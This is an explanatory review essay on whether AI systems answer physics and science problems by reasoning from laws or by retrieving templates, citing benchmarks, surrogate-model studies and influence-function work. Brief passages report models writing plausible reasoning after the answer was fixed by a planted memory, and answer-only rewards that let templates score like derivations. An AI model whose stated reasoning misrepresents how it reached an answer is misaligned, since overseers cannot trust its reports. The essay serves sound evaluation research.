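# Telling reasoning from laws apart from pattern retrieval in tests of AI scientific ability

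## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to set up calculations, analyse data and plan experiments, and they judge those systems largely by how many scientific questions they answer correctly. A system can reach a correct answer either by deriving it from a governing law or by retrieval. A governing law is a compact rule, such as an equation of motion, that fixes what happens across a class of situations. Retrieval means producing the answer from stored cases, templates or associations without deriving it from a law. For example, if asked how long a stone takes to fall 20 metres, a system could apply the law of free fall and get about two seconds, or it could return "about two seconds" because thousands of textbook pages contain that exercise. An examiner who sees only the answer has to give full marks in both cases.

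Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue for this reason that accuracy on final answers is a poor guide to how a system reached them. Some questions can be answered by only one route. Their example of pure recall is naming the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The name "appeal to ignorance" can't be derived, so it must be already known. Physics questions are harder to interpret because they can usually be answered by either route. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) notes that the standard conclusions of real physics appear repeatedly in the text used to train models.

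Sometimes the two routes lead to different answers. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 67 problems in atmospheric science and changed one condition in each so that the usual method no longer applied. In one problem, two balls 4 cm across start with their centres 8 cm apart on a frictionless plane at 43° north and move straight at each other at equal speeds. The Earth's rotation bends each path to the right, and the task is to find the speed at which the balls just miss. The usual method assumes that the sideways drift is tiny compared with the distance travelled, but here each ball has to drift about 2 cm in the 4 cm before the midpoint. The exact solution is a circular path of radius 3 cm for each ball and a speed of about 3.0 millionths of a metre per second. The usual method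 gives a radius of 4 cm and a speed of about 4.0 millionths. Nine model configurations tried the problem three times each, and 18 of the 27 runs returned the usual method's wrong value.

That looks like retrieval of a template, although a hurried student who knows the law might make the same slip. The effect's strength depends heavily on the model. The weakest configuration failed 36% of the altered problems whose originals it could solve, while the strongest two, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed 3%. The 3% is probably too low, as Ran and colleagues acknowledge, because GPT-5.5 proposed most of the alterations and a problem entered the set only if a leading model could solve it. Scores hardly moved when they changed just the numbers or the wording and left the physics alone, so a test limited to those changes would have shown no sign of templates.

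### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that predicts text. In pre-training, its developers split an enormous body of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the numbers until the network gives a high probability to the token that comes next. To predict the last line of a worked physics solution, the network has to produce the right result. It can do this by storing the solution or by acquiring something that works like the law, and the training procedure doesn't determine which.

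Post-training follows, and its most important method for scientific questions is reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind of attempt more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes this in unusual detail. DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese company, started from a pre-trained model, sampled 16 attempts at each question, and rewarded a correct final answer in the required format, without constraining the steps in between. The model's average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its attempts also grew longer, and it checked earlier steps and changed approach more often, though the company had not explicitly taught it to do any of this.

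Models of this sort are known as reasoning models. Before the final answer they write out working, sometimes many thousands of tokens of it, and each step can build on the steps before. This lets a model complete derivations too long for a single pass through the network. Ran and colleagues found that switching reasoning on cut the failure rate on their altered problems for every model they tested both with and without it. For DeepSeek-V4-flash, the rate fell from 21% to 6%. But visible working does not establish how the model reached its answer. If the reward depends on the final answer, a model that applies a well-chosen template gets the same reward as one that derives the answer.

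### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers, which lets people compare systems. AtmosCoder-Bench, the main set built by Ran and colleagues, has 436 problems from 13 textbooks. For each problem, the model writes a short program, and the evaluators run it and accept a result within 5% of the reference value. Scores ranged from 41.1% to 97.6%.

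The marking rule can greatly affect scores. Ran and colleagues tested models on a separate set of multiple-choice questions in the same field, comparing their scores when they chose among four options with their scores when they had to compute the number unaided. Even after a correction for lucky guesses, models scored 12 to 39 percentage points higher with the options, depending on the model and on whether questions with faulty answer keys were included. In some responses, the model reached a wrong value, noted that it was not on the list, and picked the nearest option.

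Construct validity is how well a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that when construct validity is weak, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. A set of textbook problems measures reasoning from laws only to the extent that retrieval cannot solve them.

### Surrogate models

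Surrogate models, another kind of neural network that scientists use, raise the same question in a form that is easier to study. A surrogate is trained on simulations or observations to stand in for a physics solver, the program that computes a system's behaviour from the governing equations. Scientists use surrogates because they are faster. In an example from *Mean--Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2026), a solver takes about 1.2 seconds to compute how a substance spreads from its source. Assessing one experimental design takes 10,000 such runs, or more than three hours. A network trained on the solver's output for 1,000 source locations gives almost the same concentrations roughly 100,000 times faster.

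A surrogate of this simple kind is trained on inputs and outputs, without the equation. It might match the solver because it has captured what the equation does in general, or because it fits a smooth curve through the cases it has stored. Language models raise the same question, but the makers of a surrogate can list everything it was trained on.

Thümmler and Kuroda (2026) used such a list in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*. They trained a surrogate for one part of a simulation of a collapsing star, the exchange between neutrinos and matter, on 2.74 million records from a simulated star of 9.6 solar masses. Because they had the complete list of training records, they could produce a test that was certainly new, a second run at finer resolution. They scored the fit on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For the change in energy,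 the surrogate scored between 0.87 and 0.94 on data held back from the original run and between 0.06 and 0.32 on the new one. Thümmler and Kuroda conclude that the network had memorised the energy exchange of its training run. "Memorised" may be too strong, because the energy change was exactly zero in 59% of steps and minute in the rest, perhaps too small for any network of this kind to learn. The surrogate predicted another output, the proportion of electrons in the matter, well on the new run, with scores of 0.90 to 0.98.

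### Inside and outside the training data

A regime is a range of conditions within which a system behaves in one characteristic way. Water in a pipe flows smoothly at low speed and turbulently at high speed. The collapsing star passes through three regimes, which Thümmler and Kuroda label infall, bounce and post-bounce, and their solver does about six times as much work per grid cell at the bounce as during infall. Because the same laws hold throughout, a derivation from them carries over from one regime to another, while a pattern stored in one may be useless in the next. Among the altered problems of Ran and colleagues, the hardest were those that pushed a standard approximation outside its valid regime. Across all configurations, 42% of these were solved, compared with 87% of the problems where the mistake to avoid was taking the wrong kind of average.

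Interpolation is prediction inside the range that the training data cover, and extrapolation is prediction outside it. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) describes a simple test of each for networks that predict how a chemical reaction proceeds over time. To test interpolation, the evaluator removes some intermediate time steps from the training data and checks the network's predictions for them. To test extrapolation, the evaluator cuts the training series short and checks the predictions for later times. Errors usually grow outside the training range, though not always severely. In *Towards Spatio-Temporal Extrapolation of Phase-Field Simulations with Convolution-Only Neural Networks* (2026), a network that simulates the changing structure of an alloy had errors below 5% during the training period and up to 15–20% afterwards, for one of the compositions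 tested. Its simulations were still very hard to distinguish from those of the numerical solver it was trained to imitate.

A held-out regime is one that a model's makers keep out of the training data so they can test the model on it. For example, someone could train a stellar surrogate on infall alone and test it on the bounce. This is a much harder test than the common one, which sets aside a random share of the records. Neighbouring moments of one simulation are nearly identical, so a random share contains little that is new. Thümmler and Kuroda call their own scores on held-back data optimistic for this reason.

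Near-copies of this sort are a mild case of contamination, which is the presence of test questions, answers or close equivalents in a model's training data or in material it can look up. Ran and colleagues found a clearer case in their textbook problems. For 12 of these problems, at least two models that had solved the original gave the original's answer again after the numbers in the question had changed.

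### Why the origin of an answer matters

Scientists routinely look things up, and a system that retrieves the right method for a familiar problem is useful. A high score earned through retrieval is also informative about work that resembles the test. But it may not predict performance on unfamiliar work, where a system that derives its answers may perform very differently from one that retrieves them, even if both have the same score.

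Research involves a good deal of unfamiliar work. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) distinguishes predicting from doing science. People give a predictive model its problem, training data and measure of success. The model need not find a question worth asking, form an explanatory hypothesis, or design an experiment to decide between hypotheses. By this standard, even an excellent predictor is not yet an AI scientist. But much of a researcher's work is routine calculation and data handling, and a system might be able to do quite a lot of that by retrieval.

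### Known and unknown training data

The makers of a surrogate can withhold a regime from its training data and then test the surrogate on it. Outsiders who test a commercial language model cannot do this, because they do not know what the developer trained it on. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names a few large sources, such as the web archive Common Crawl. It describes the rest in broad categories, including private datasets "covering diverse domains and content types", so readers cannot tell whether the data included a particular physics problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, offered in two configurations called Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes the data as a "proprietary mix" and gives a knowledge cut-off of June 2026.

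Anthropic discloses more than most of its competitors. It ranked second in 2025 among the six companies that Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* has scored in all three editions. The field as a whole has become more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data is among the subjects on which companies disclose least.

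One way around the problem is to build a language model whose training data are fully known. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pre-trained small models only on computer-generated word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so longer problems were a held-out regime. They then applied reinforcement learning and counted a problem as within a model's reach if at least one of 128 attempts got both the steps and the answer right. Reinforcement learning on problems of the familiar length made the first attempt more reliable but brought no new problems within reach. Reinforcement learning on slightly longer problems, of 11 to 14 operations, did bring new ones within reach, including some of 15 to 20 operations that the pre-trained model almost never solved. Whether reinforcement learning sharpened an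 old ability or added a new one thus depended on what pre-training had already covered, which outsiders don't know for a commercial model. These were tiny models doing school arithmetic, and the result may not carry over in detail to systems trained on trillions of tokens.

Evaluators of commercial models need other methods. In a perturbation test, they change the numbers or wording of a known problem but keep the method of solution the same. In an altered-law test, they set problems in an invented world whose physical laws differ from ours. They can also ask about results that appeared after the training cut-off, the date when the model's training data ends. This last method works only if the developer reports the date accurately and the model cannot search the web during the test.

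## What it means to reason from a law and to retrieve a pattern

All of these methods require a standard for what counts as reasoning from a law. The words "reasoning" and "retrieval" are too coarse for this, because there are several ways to reach an answer between reciting it and deriving it.

### Grades between recall and derivation

Suppose someone asks an AI system how long a one-metre pendulum on Earth, released at 30 degrees from the vertical, takes to swing across and back. The answer is about 2.04 seconds. The crudest way to get it is verbatim recall, in which the system has stored the exact question and repeats the stored answer. This method fails if the length changes to 1.3 metres, because the system has no stored answer for that length.

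A system can handle that change with a template, which is a stored worked solution with gaps for the numbers. It fills the gaps with the new numbers, and this works until a problem breaks an assumption built into the template, as happened with the colliding balls of Ran and colleagues. A system can also interpolate between stored cases without a worked solution. If it has stored the periods at 20 and 40 degrees, it can return a value in between for 30 degrees, much as a simple surrogate model would.

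A system can also retrieve a procedure for a whole type of problem. For the pendulum, the procedure might be to write down the forces, form the equation of motion and step it forward in time. Derivation from a stated law is furthest from retrieval. The system starts from the equation of motion and works out what follows for this case, including which approximations are safe.

Retrieving a procedure is hard to separate from deriving, since every derivation uses methods learned earlier. The two also work well together. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) describes *Reasoning Memory*, a system that turns earlier worked solutions into a store of methods that a reasoning model can consult while it works on a new problem. The store improved the results of several models on mathematics, science and coding tasks, even though these models could already write out long reasoning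 of their own.

### Law use as dependence

One way to distinguish reasoning from a law from retrieving a pattern is by what the answers depend on. A system uses a law, over some range of problems, if its answers change as the law requires when the law or a relevant quantity changes, and stay the same when an irrelevant quantity changes. For small swings of a pendulum, making the string four times longer should double the period, while making the bob four times heavier should leave the period unchanged.

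*The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (Kortemeyer, 2025) includes a problem with changes of both kinds. A 60 kg woman stands on a scale in an elevator. The elevator and scale have a combined mass of 815 kg, and the cable pulls upwards with 9,410 newtons. The scale reads 645 newtons, which is her share of the total mass multiplied by the cable's pull. The strength of gravity cancels out, so the scale would still read 645 on the Moon if the cable's pull were the same. If a toddler with a fifth of her mass takes her place, the scale reads 137 newtons, which is more than a fifth of 645 (129) because the total mass has fallen too. Students who put numbers into formulas straight away tend to miss both points. GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, worked in symbols, showed that gravity cancels and got all three readings right.

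That is how a solver using the law should behave, but it is only one problem. Kortemeyer had also built a study around this problem about a decade earlier, so the model may have learned from a discussion of it. To claim that answers depend on a law is to claim how they would change across many variations of a problem, and evaluators can test only a sample of those.

Dependence also comes in degrees. A system's answers might respond correctly to the length of a pendulum and ignore the strength of gravity.

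### Three ways to time a pendulum

The law for an ideal pendulum is θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ, where θ is the angle from the vertical, θ″ the angular acceleration, g the strength of gravity and L the length. For small angles, in radians, sin θ is almost equal to θ. Replacing sin θ with θ gives the small-angle law, T₀ = 2π√(L/g), in which the period is the same for every width of swing. The true period is 1.002 times T₀ for a release at 10 degrees, 1.017 times at 30 degrees and 1.180 times at 90 degrees.

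Three methods predict a pendulum's period well for swings up to 30 degrees. The first is to look up the nearest entry in a table of periods measured on Earth with a one-metre pendulum at angles up to 30 degrees. The second is the small-angle law. The third is numerical integration, in which a program starts with the pendulum at rest, computes its acceleration from the full equation, advances its angle and velocity by a thousandth of a second, and repeats until the swing is complete. The comparison below also includes a smooth curve through the measured periods, which extends them to wider angles.

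| Method | Earth, 30° | Earth, 90° | Error at 90° on Earth | Moon, 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True period | 2.04 s | 2.37 s | | 5.83 s |
| Table of cases up to 30° | 2.04 s | 2.04 s | 14% | 2.04 s |
| Small-angle law | 2.01 s | 2.01 s | 15% | 4.94 s |
| Numerical integration | 2.04 s | 2.37 s | close to 0% | 5.83 s |
| Curve through the table | 2.04 s | 2.32 s | 2% | 2.32 s |

At 90 degrees on Earth, the table of cases is slightly more accurate than the small-angle law. An examiner who took failure outside the familiar range as proof of retrieval would therefore be wrong about the small-angle law, which is a real law applied at an angle too large for it to hold. The two can be told apart on the Moon, where the small-angle answer is still 15% too short but correctly grows by a factor of 2.46, while the table's answer doesn't change.

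The curve contains no physics, only the observation that the period grows roughly with the square of the angle, but it comes within 2% of the true period at three times the widest angle in the table. An examiner who stopped at 90 degrees on Earth might well make the opposite error and mistake the curve for the law. At 170 degrees, the curve gives 3.13 seconds, while the true period is 4.89 seconds.

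Evaluators can also change the law itself. Suppose the force pulling the pendulum back grew in proportion to the angle instead of its sine. Every swing would then take 2.01 seconds. A program integrating the new equation would give this result, but so would the unchanged small-angle formula, because it is exact under the new law. An altered-law test is informative only where the answer from the old law is wrong under the new one.

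### From success on a new problem to reasoning

People often argue from a model's success to its reasoning. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The system solved a problem that was not in its training data.
2. A system that only retrieves can solve only problems that were in its training data.
3. So the system reasoned.

Even if outsiders could be sure that a problem was new to a commercial model, a system that only retrieves patterns could still solve it. A template works with new numbers, and a curve fitted to pendulum measurements gives a good answer at an angle that nobody measured. Networks trained on planetary orbits have predicted new orbits well without learning the law of gravitation.

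The philosopher Ned Block took the point much further in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he imagined a machine that holds a conversation by lookup. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are sensible. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. After the questioner replies, it repeats the search using all three lines. The machine can respond sensibly to anything, yet Block holds that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliant moves, but we can't judge his own chess ability from them.

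Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, marks it as unintelligent.

A more practical objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block puts the number of exchanges at around 10¹⁵⁰⁰, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his target is a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. Evaluators, however, want to know how existing systems work, so storage limits give them good reason to rule out some explanations. A physics problem with six quantities, each given to three significant figures, has about 5 × 10¹⁷ versions even with the decimal points fixed. Even 100 trillion (10¹⁴) tokens of training text could contain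 only a tiny fraction of them, so a model trained on that much text could not have stored every version.

But storage limits rule out only word-for-word recall. One template covers all 5 × 10¹⁷ versions and needs almost no storage. Block saw this too, and suggested that a modest store of conversations plus a "bag of tricks" might do as well as most people.

The argument from success therefore needs to rest on a better premise, that no case, template or curve the system could plausibly hold would give the right answers to all the problems it solved. This premise is false if the problems differ only in their numbers, but much more believable if some of them change gravity, break a standard approximation or include a quantity that should cancel. Even then, the conclusion is only probable, as are most conclusions about hidden causes.

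### From failure on a changed problem to retrieval

The opposite argument starts from a failure:

1. The system solved a problem and then failed when someone changed it.
2. The same law governs both versions, so a system that used the law would have solved both.
3. So the system retrieved its answer to the original.

Reasoning from a law can still produce a wrong answer. Someone who applies the small-angle law at 10 degrees and again at 90 is reasoning from a law both times, but the second answer is wrong because the law holds only for small angles. A system may also know the right law and make a mistake in applying it.

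Cognitive scientists have a standard distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes an example from infancy. When psychologists show babies objects that seem to float without support, the babies stare for longer, as if surprised, so they do expect things to fall. They still drop their favourite toys with no apparent concern for gravity, because they lack the hand control to act on that expectation.

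Sometimes a failure does reflect missing knowledge. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, and the shape of their vocal tract might be the only reason. To remove that obstacle, researchers taught the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never its grammar. Firestone advises removing the obstacles to performance first, then seeing whether the failure persists.

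*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models. The obstacles models face include a limit on answer length, an awkward answer format and long arithmetic without a calculator. Ran and colleagues removed the need for long arithmetic by having models write programs.

Critics may also hold models to a standard that people don't meet. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a bias called "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated view of human competence. If trained physicists also make mistakes on a changed problem, a model's mistakes on it are poor evidence that it hasn't learned the law.

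These objections weaken the argument from failure but don't defeat it, because wrong answers can still indicate how a model reached them. Calculation slips tend to produce varied wrong answers. If a model instead keeps giving the original problem's answer after the numbers have changed, as happened with some of the textbook problems of Ran and colleagues, retrieval is by far the most likely explanation. And if the model can handle an equally difficult change that leaves the usual method valid, difficulty alone doesn't explain why it fails when the method no longer applies.

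### How physicists recognise a problem

Human experts also retrieve patterns. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil and paper. The undergraduates tended to sort by the objects in the problem, grouping problems about blocks on inclined planes together. The doctoral students sorted by the law that governed the solution, such as the conservation of energy or Newton's second law, even when the objects had nothing in common. They also took longer, at 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

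In a later experiment, Chi and her colleagues had two experienced physicists think aloud while reading problems. One of them named a possible principle after reading, on average, a fifth of each problem. In a problem about a block falling onto a spring, the words "dropped from a height" alone made her suspect conservation of energy. She then tested this idea by checking that there was a clear before and after and that friction took no energy away. A novice given the same problem recalled one formula for gravity and another for springs, and set the two forces equal. That gives the compression at which the block could rest on the spring, not the much larger maximum compression.

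An expert recalls a principle from a few surface cues, much as someone might recall a template. The difference is that she then checks that the principle applies and derives the answer from it.

The contrast between experts and novices is less sharp than the study by Chi and colleagues suggests. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh repeated the exercise with three whole classes, using some of the original problems, and got different results. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that misleading surface similarities clearly hurt experts' judgements as well. Their novices relied mostly on surface features but could use principles, so a person who sorts by surface features may still know the law.

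Kortemeyer tried the sorting task on GPT-5 Thinking with 60 questions from two of his old final exams. The model grouped them by method of solution, under headings such as energy, circuits and fluids. He concludes that it did not sort like a novice, which is correct by the criteria of the original study. But the headings also resemble textbook chapters, and a system could assign many of the questions to chapters by their vocabulary alone.

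*PhySense* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of whether models use principles. It has 380 new physics problems that an expert can solve quickly with the right principle, such as a symmetry or a conservation law. In one, 25 points form a five-by-five square grid, with identical resistors between neighbours. One corner is at zero volts, the opposite corner is at V, and a third corner is at V/2. The grid is symmetric about the diagonal through that third corner, so every point on the diagonal is also at V/2. Without the symmetry, a solver has to solve 22 equations for 22 unknown voltages.

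The models did badly, though newer ones have since replaced them. With no hints, OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 35.3% of the problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode 28.4%, and DeepSeek-R1 8.9%. Reasoning models wrote around 10,000 tokens per problem, while Xu and colleagues estimate that a physicist would need about 100. Strict marking accounts for some of the failures. One question about the electric field of a charged square has 26 options, seven of them correct, and a model scores nothing unless it picks exactly those seven.

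Hints about the relevant principle raised the three scores by less than three points each. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may already know when to use a principle but then misapply it. In that case, the failure would come after the models recall the law. In at least one case, however, a model seems to have lacked the knowledge, since o4-mini-high overlooked a time-reversal symmetry even after a hint to look for symmetries.

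A model that writes out the 22 equations and solves them gives a long, clumsy answer, but it still derives that answer from the laws of circuits. By the dependence standard, it uses those laws as much as the physicist who spots the symmetry does. To test for law use, an evaluator could set the third corner to V/3 instead. The symmetry argument would no longer apply, and every unfixed voltage on the diagonal would drop below V/2, so a model that had only learned to answer "V/2 on the diagonal" would be wrong.

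### Recalling a law and then deriving from it

If a model remembers Newton's second law from a textbook and works out an answer from it, the model has retrieved the law, but the answer still counts as law use because it depends on the law in the right way. Physics students don't discover Newton's laws either. What a model learned from its training data is a separate question from how its answer depends on what it learned.

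In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied how pretraining documents influenced the answers of two Cohere models, one with 7 billion parameters and the other with 35 billion. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one document had been missing from its training, because retraining the model without each document in turn would take far too much computation. They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points.

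For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, it appeared there twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The influential documents for these questions contained procedures instead. On slope questions, the top 100 documents included a formula or computer code for finding a slope for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced the response to one slope question also tended to influence the responses to the others, even when the numbers in the questions differed.

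This is reasonable evidence against verbatim recall on these tasks. It doesn't show whether the model derives its answers or fills in a template, since a model that had learned the slope formula and just inserted the numbers would produce the same evidence. The documents were also only a sample of the training data, so influential documents outside the sample might contain the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because some of the answers, or steps towards them, were in the sample and ranked low in influence.

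It is also uncertain whether influence functions identify the training text that a model's knowledge came from. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence*, using small models that they trained themselves. They removed every training sentence containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact and trained a second model without those sentences, which let them check where the knowledge had come from. They then checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences. On average, influence functions found relevant text, but some highly ranked sentences lacked the pattern or fact, and the results varied with the method, model size and kind of knowledge. The broad contrast that Ruis and colleagues found between facts and procedures may well hold, but the absence of an answer from a list of 500 documents is weaker evidence than it looked in 2024.

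Establishing dependence requires an intervention; history alone is not enough. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) intervened on 11 reasoning models, using multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. To test whether the answer depended on the written reasoning, they added a false cue at the end of it, for instance that a reliable expert favoured option B. To test whether it depended on memory, they trained the model to associate the question with a wrong answer. Both interventions changed answers in every setting. When the cue and the planted memory pointed to different options, some answers matched the cue and others matched the memory.

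Planted memories had less effect in mathematics and logic than in other subjects, and less on larger models. They had more effect on models trained to imitate another model's worked solutions than on models trained by reinforcement learning. The models trained by imitation were also more likely to write a plausible argument for the planted answer, so their written reasoning looked like a derivation even though the answer had come first.

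The results with false cues are harder to interpret. The cues mostly didn't change the models' answers to mathematical questions, which Wang and colleagues interpret as the models' confidence in their original reasoning. But the cues would also have no effect if the answers didn't depend on the written reasoning at all. A cue about an expert's opinion also tests whether a model defers to experts more than whether it derives its answer. A closer test of whether a model uses a law would change one physical quantity partway through the working and check whether the final answer changes by the amount the law requires.

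## What counts as extrapolation, and how scientific models behave outside their training range

A test on a held-out regime is informative only if the withheld cases lie beyond what the training data cover. "Beyond" is hard to define when a problem has more than one or two quantities.

### The convex hull

When only one quantity varies, it is easy to tell whether a case is outside the training range. A table of pendulum periods for swings up to 30 degrees doesn't cover a swing of 90 degrees. With several quantities, extrapolation is usually defined using the convex hull of the training cases, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If the cases are points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Prediction inside the hull is interpolation, and prediction outside it is extrapolation. If a network is trained on gases that range from hot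 and thin to cold and dense, a hot, dense gas is outside the hull, even though the training data include both its temperature and its density.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) adopts this definition and notes that when each case consists of many numbers, even a test case drawn in the same way as the training cases usually falls outside their hull. This happens because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, for example, the outermost 5% of the radius holds 99.4% of the volume.

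Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, used this fact against the common belief that neural networks work well because they interpolate. They cite a theorem about N training cases spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new case lies inside their hull goes to zero if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and to one if N is above it. The threshold is about 670,000 cases for 50 dimensions and about 11 trillion for 100. Even a 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph has 3,072 dimensions.

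Their experiments on real images agree with the theorem. The image-recognition network they used turns each picture into 512 internal numbers. When they looked at 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, between 90% and 95% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images, depending on the image collection. With 30 numbers, between 0% and 14% did. Networks of this kind recognise new images well, so lying outside the hull doesn't by itself make a prediction bad. Nearly every correct answer would count as extrapolation in this sense, so extrapolation is not evidence that the model used a law.

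One problem with the hull definition is that the same case can fall inside or outside the hull, depending on which variables describe it. For example, if someone records the horizontal and vertical position of the tip of a clock's hand at a hundred moments, every other position of the tip lies on the same circle, and so outside the polygon whose corners are the recorded positions. By the hull definition, predicting any of them is extrapolation. If the hand's angle is used instead, nearly every new position lies between two recorded ones, so predicting it is interpolation.

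Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, made this reply with experiments. Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and photographs, then trained a second network to compress the first one's 128 internal numbers. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the accuracy, and in that smaller space nearly all the test images lay inside the hull. With 16 numbers only about half did, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare how well hull membership and distance to the nearest training image predicted errors. Distance predicted them much better. The network was more likely to misclassify an image inside the hull but far from every training image than one just outside the hull with a training image close by.

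Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated the appeal to compressed descriptions. They applied eight standard compression methods to the corners of high-dimensional cubes, each of which lies outside the hull of the others. In the resulting two-dimensional pictures, some corners appeared to lie inside the hull, so compression can make extrapolation look like interpolation. Bonnasse-Gahot's networks kept their accuracy after compression, which suggests that little important information was lost, but they were simple networks sorting images into ten classes. There is no dispute that hull membership is a poor guide to errors.

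### Definitions that suit scientific tests

Physicists can usually describe a case with quantities such as viscosity, temperature and wind speed. Each is a single number with its own meaning, so a test can withhold everything above or below a certain value. *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems* (2026) does this for a network that predicts how a flow carries a substance along. The values at the edge of the region lay between −10 and 10 during training, and between 10 and 15 or between −15 and −10 in the test. The paper also explains that new random cases are not enough to test extrapolation, because the velocity fields in its ordinary test set were not in the training data but their overall magnitude could still fall inside the training range.

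A test of extrapolation may need to withhold values of a combination of inputs, rather than of each input separately. Engineers characterise a flow by its Reynolds number, Re = UL/ν, where U is the speed, L the size and ν the viscosity. Suppose someone trains a network on flow past a small cylinder and tests it on the same fluid moving half as fast past a cylinder twice as wide. Both the size and the speed are new, but Re is unchanged, so the flow is an enlarged copy of the old one and the network could pass by rescaling a stored case. To test the network in a new regime, the test flow must have a value of Re that was not in the training data.

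When no single quantity can define the training range, as with molecules, evaluators can measure the distance from each test case to the nearest training case. They have to choose a measure of distance, and a poor choice may make a test case seem far from a training case it closely resembles. They also need the training data, so outsiders can't use this method for a commercial language model.

These definitions establish where a test case lies relative to the training data, but not how well a model must perform there. Rowan (2026), in *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, proposes that a scientific model generalises if its error stays below a chosen tolerance throughout a chosen region outside the training data. Engineers already expect this of their equations. An engineer can use a metal's stiffness, measured on a small sample, to design a large structure without knowing exactly how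 the sample was deformed in the test. In most of machine learning, "generalisation" requires only success on new cases that are statistically similar to the training cases.

### Why standard networks continue in straight lines

Many functions can fit the same training data but disagree elsewhere. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to adopt when several fit the data. Rowan trained ten networks from different random starting points on the same noise-free data. The networks agreed inside the training range and tended to diverge outside it.

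The bias has a simple form in ReLU networks, a very common type. Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Each unit therefore contributes a straight line with one bend, so the network's curve is made of straight pieces. Training puts the bends where there are data to fit, and beyond the last bend the network continues in a straight line.

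Suppose such a network has learned y = x² on the range from −1 to 1. Its error within that range might be too small to see on a graph. At x = 1 the curve has height 1 and slope 2. If the network continues with that slope, it gives 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 at x = 3, where the correct value is 9, and 19 at x = 10, where the correct value is 100.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a version of this for two-layer networks with infinitely many units, trained in infinitely small steps. Along any direction away from the origin, the slope of the prediction approaches a constant, and the difference between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. In their experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became almost perfectly straight just outside the training range.

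Straight-line extrapolation is correct for a linear rule, but only if the training data vary in enough directions. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant during training, their networks extrapolated even linear rules badly. A physical equivalent would be training a network only on pendulums on Earth. Those data don't show how the period depends on gravity, so a correct answer for the Moon would have to come from another source.

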